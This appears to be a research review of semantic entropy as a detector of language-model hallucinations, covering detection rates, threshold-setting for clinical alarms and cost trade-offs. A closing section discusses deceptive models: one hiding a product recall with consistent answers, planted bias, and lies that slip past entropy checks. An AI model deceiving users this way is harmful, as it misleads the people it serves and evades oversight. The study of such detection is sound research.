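Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of persistent errors, which no prompt corrects, and 36% of recoverable ones. The rates can be this close because a model making a persistent error doesn't always repeat the same wrong answer. If it knows nothing about an economist, it may give a different wrong birth date each time, and sampling can expose these guesses.

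When the prompts also allowed the model to say "I don't know", many questions moved to the expressed-uncertainty class, and persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all errors. The detectors were given only the original questions. They missed 50% of the remaining persistent errors, which the model made even when it could decline to answer, and still missed 36% of the recoverable ones. The exact gap is uncertain because the results varied widely between detectors and come from only two models.

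### Is it only clustering?

In their position paper, Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty measurement for language models is "just" unsupervised clustering, which groups unlabelled items by similarity. Clustering can show that points lie close together but not that a cluster corresponds to anything outside the data. Likewise, agreement among answers does not show that they are true. Their talk slides give the example of a model that answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia, and a user who trusts the answer because the model seems confident.

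They add that the scores depend on settings such as the sampling temperature and the entailment threshold, and that nobody can observe a model's true uncertainty. Researchers therefore have to test the scores against correctness labels, which are unreliable for open-ended answers. Chen and colleagues want detectors that use correctness labels or check individual claims against outside sources.

They consider the objection that uncertainty scores are supposed to measure a model's belief. If training has made a model confident in a falsehood, a good score should show that confidence, and the training is at fault. They answer that such a score is no use as a safeguard, and that researchers already judge scores by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. They also reject the view that consistency is a good enough proxy for correctness. They argue that high average AUROCs mostly reflect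 easy cases, where the model is uncertain about its errors.

Consistent answers can be false, but consistency is still evidence against confabulation. If a model guesses evenly among five answers, the chance that ten samples all agree is (1/5)⁹, or about one in two million, so ten matching answers practically rule out that kind of guessing. They are weaker evidence against a lopsided guess, since a model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 11% of cases. They are not evidence against a learned misconception, which a model can also repeat consistently.

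On this reply, the criticism about confident errors is right, but the word "just" is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had already conceded that the method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy. In a University of Oxford news release about the 2024 study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. The supervised detectors that Chen and colleagues prefer also have limits, since Cho and colleagues' probes transferred poorly.

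Chen and colleagues also recommend measuring how many errors a detector catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This test is demanding for a score based on ten samples, because the score can take only a limited number of values. If more than 0.1% of right answers get the maximum score of 2.30, no threshold can flag any answers and still meet the target. The test would not help the score detect errors that the model repeats in every sample, which score 0, but it would reveal these misses when a good average might hide them.

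### From a score to an alarm

To use the score as an alarm, someone has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a clinic asks a model 1,000 questions and flags every answer whose entropy is above some threshold:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Confabulations | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Repeated errors | 40 | 2 | 38 |

The alarm is useful because wrong answers make up 10% of all answers but only 5.8% of those it doesn't flag. But 90 of its 140 warnings are false, and repeated errors make up 76% of the errors it misses, compared with 40% of all errors. If staff check unflagged answers less carefully because the alarm seems to work, they may catch fewer repeated errors than before. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate", which is reasonable for confabulations but not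 for errors like the tetracycline answer.

Grouping mistakes change these numbers. If false splits push another 40 right answers over the threshold, the clinic gets 180 warnings, of which only 50 are real. Staff who see mostly false warnings may start to ignore them. If false merges hide a quarter of the 48 detected confabulations, the number missed doubles from 12 to 24.

A threshold chosen on short factual answers may fail on other kinds of answers. Ten correct answers to a trivia question usually form one group and score 0, so a threshold of 0.3 might work well. If the model instead writes a paragraph each time, a strict judge might put every correct answer in its own group, for a score of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The alarm would then flag every question, even if wrong answers still tended to score higher than right ones when scores were below that maximum. A judge that separates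 hedged answers from plain ones will also cause false alarms. The clinic would need to choose its threshold using answers of the same length and style as those it expects in use.

Researchers also use different thresholds for the entailment test. Bera et al. and Pishehvar et al. merge two answers if the NLI model gives entailment a probability of about 0.5 in both directions. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026), which describes a system for medical diagnosis, requires 0.7. If the entailment probabilities between two diagnoses were 0.65 in one direction and 0.80 in the other, the diagnoses would count as the same under the lower threshold and as different under the higher one.

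The diagnosis system's formula causes a bigger problem. The system asks for several lists of possible diagnoses, pools them, groups the diagnoses, and divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups. Suppose every list contains the same three diagnoses. Each group then has a third of the pooled diagnoses, and the score is 1, the maximum, although the lists agree completely. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of groups also breaks the rule that splitting a group never lowers the score. Two equal groups score 1, but if the judge wrongly splits one of them into groups with shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the score drops to 0.86. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples, as Pishehvar and colleagues do, avoids this second problem.

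In medicine, deciding which answers count as the same is partly a clinical decision. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how details about patients affect a model's medical answers, uses a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or class of drug. Five answers of "amoxicillin" and five of "ampicillin", both penicillins, could have a semantic entropy of 0 under this rule and 0.69 if only identical drugs were grouped. The paper acknowledges that grouping is "inherently underdetermined" and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping. That may be enough for studying averages over many questions, but not for an alarm about one prescription, because one reasonable grouping can trigger the alarm when another does not.

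The researchers left fuller evaluation by human experts to future work. People have sometimes helped to set the cut-off. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), a study of several languages, drew on native speakers' evaluations when choosing to group answers with an embedding similarity above 0.75. A clinic could ask doctors to evaluate answers to its own questions to help set its cut-off.

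Alarms also cost money to run. Suppose a system draws k answers from a small model for every question and passes a fraction r of questions to a larger model, which costs γ times as much per answer. Pishehvar and colleagues show that this is cheaper than always using the larger model only if

γ > k/(1 − r).

With ten samples per question and 30% of questions passed on, this method costs less than sending every question straight to the larger model only if the larger model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer. In one tested pair, the larger model was only about twelve times the size of the smaller one, so sending it every question would probably have cost less. Passing a question on also helps only if the larger model can answer it correctly. On PopQA, both models often lacked the relevant fact, so even perfect detection of wrong answers could have improved the results very little.

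### What agreement says about honesty

An answer's honesty depends on how it relates to what the model has reason to treat as true. Semantic entropy only compares answers with one another, so it cannot measure this. In the recall example, ten false assurances that the heater is safe score 0, just like ten correct answers of "Paris". A deceptive model that changed its cover story on every run would score high, as would an honest model that was guessing.

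Farquhar and colleagues did not test a model with an incentive to deceive. The closest evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who trained models to be negative about a public figure and used low entropy, together with disagreement from other models, as the warning sign. Their result shows that training can make a slanted answer very consistent, although a planted bias is not the same as a lie.

By itself, a low score therefore shows only that a model's answers agreed by one judge's standard, for one prompt and one set of sampling settings. If the score has worked well on similar questions with the same model, the answer is also probably not a confabulation. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, goes further and treats low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". This is a reasonable inference on questions where most errors are arbitrary, but not on TruthfulQA,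 and a low score doesn't justify calling the model honest in either case.

Checking the answer against a reliable source can show that it is false, but the error could be an honest mistake. Evidence of dishonesty must also show that the model had access to the truth. In the recall example, it had access because the notice is in its instructions. In other cases, Kim and colleagues' test can help, because a correct answer to a reworded question shows that the model can produce the fact. Even then, the original wording may have caused the error.

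Researchers can also vary the model's motive, for example by asking about the heater ten times with the instruction to hide the recall and ten times without it. If the model always says "yes" with the instruction and always says "no" without it, each set of answers has an entropy of 0, but the two sets combined have an entropy of 0.69. The change in the answer is much better evidence of deception than the entropy of either set alone.

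Comparing models can reveal errors that a single model makes consistently. *CoE* (2026) points out that several models can each have low entropy but give different answers. If only one answer is correct, at least some of the models must be wrong. Agreement is less informative because models trained on similar text may share a misconception. Disagreement also doesn't show that any of the models is lying.

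A model's internal state might provide more direct evidence. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question on which a very small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, although its internal state resembled states associated with uncertainty. Cho and colleagues changed the internal state of Qwen2-7B along the direction that their probe used to separate right answers from wrong ones. The error rate on TruthfulQA was 61% when they pushed one way and 52% when they pushed the other. Random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe had found something that helps to produce the answers.

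But these probes were trained on labels for right and wrong answers, not honest and dishonest ones, so a high reading might only mean that an answer resembles a familiar misconception. A test for dishonesty would need both false answers from models known to have had the correct information, such as the chatbot with the recall notice, and false answers from models that never had it.
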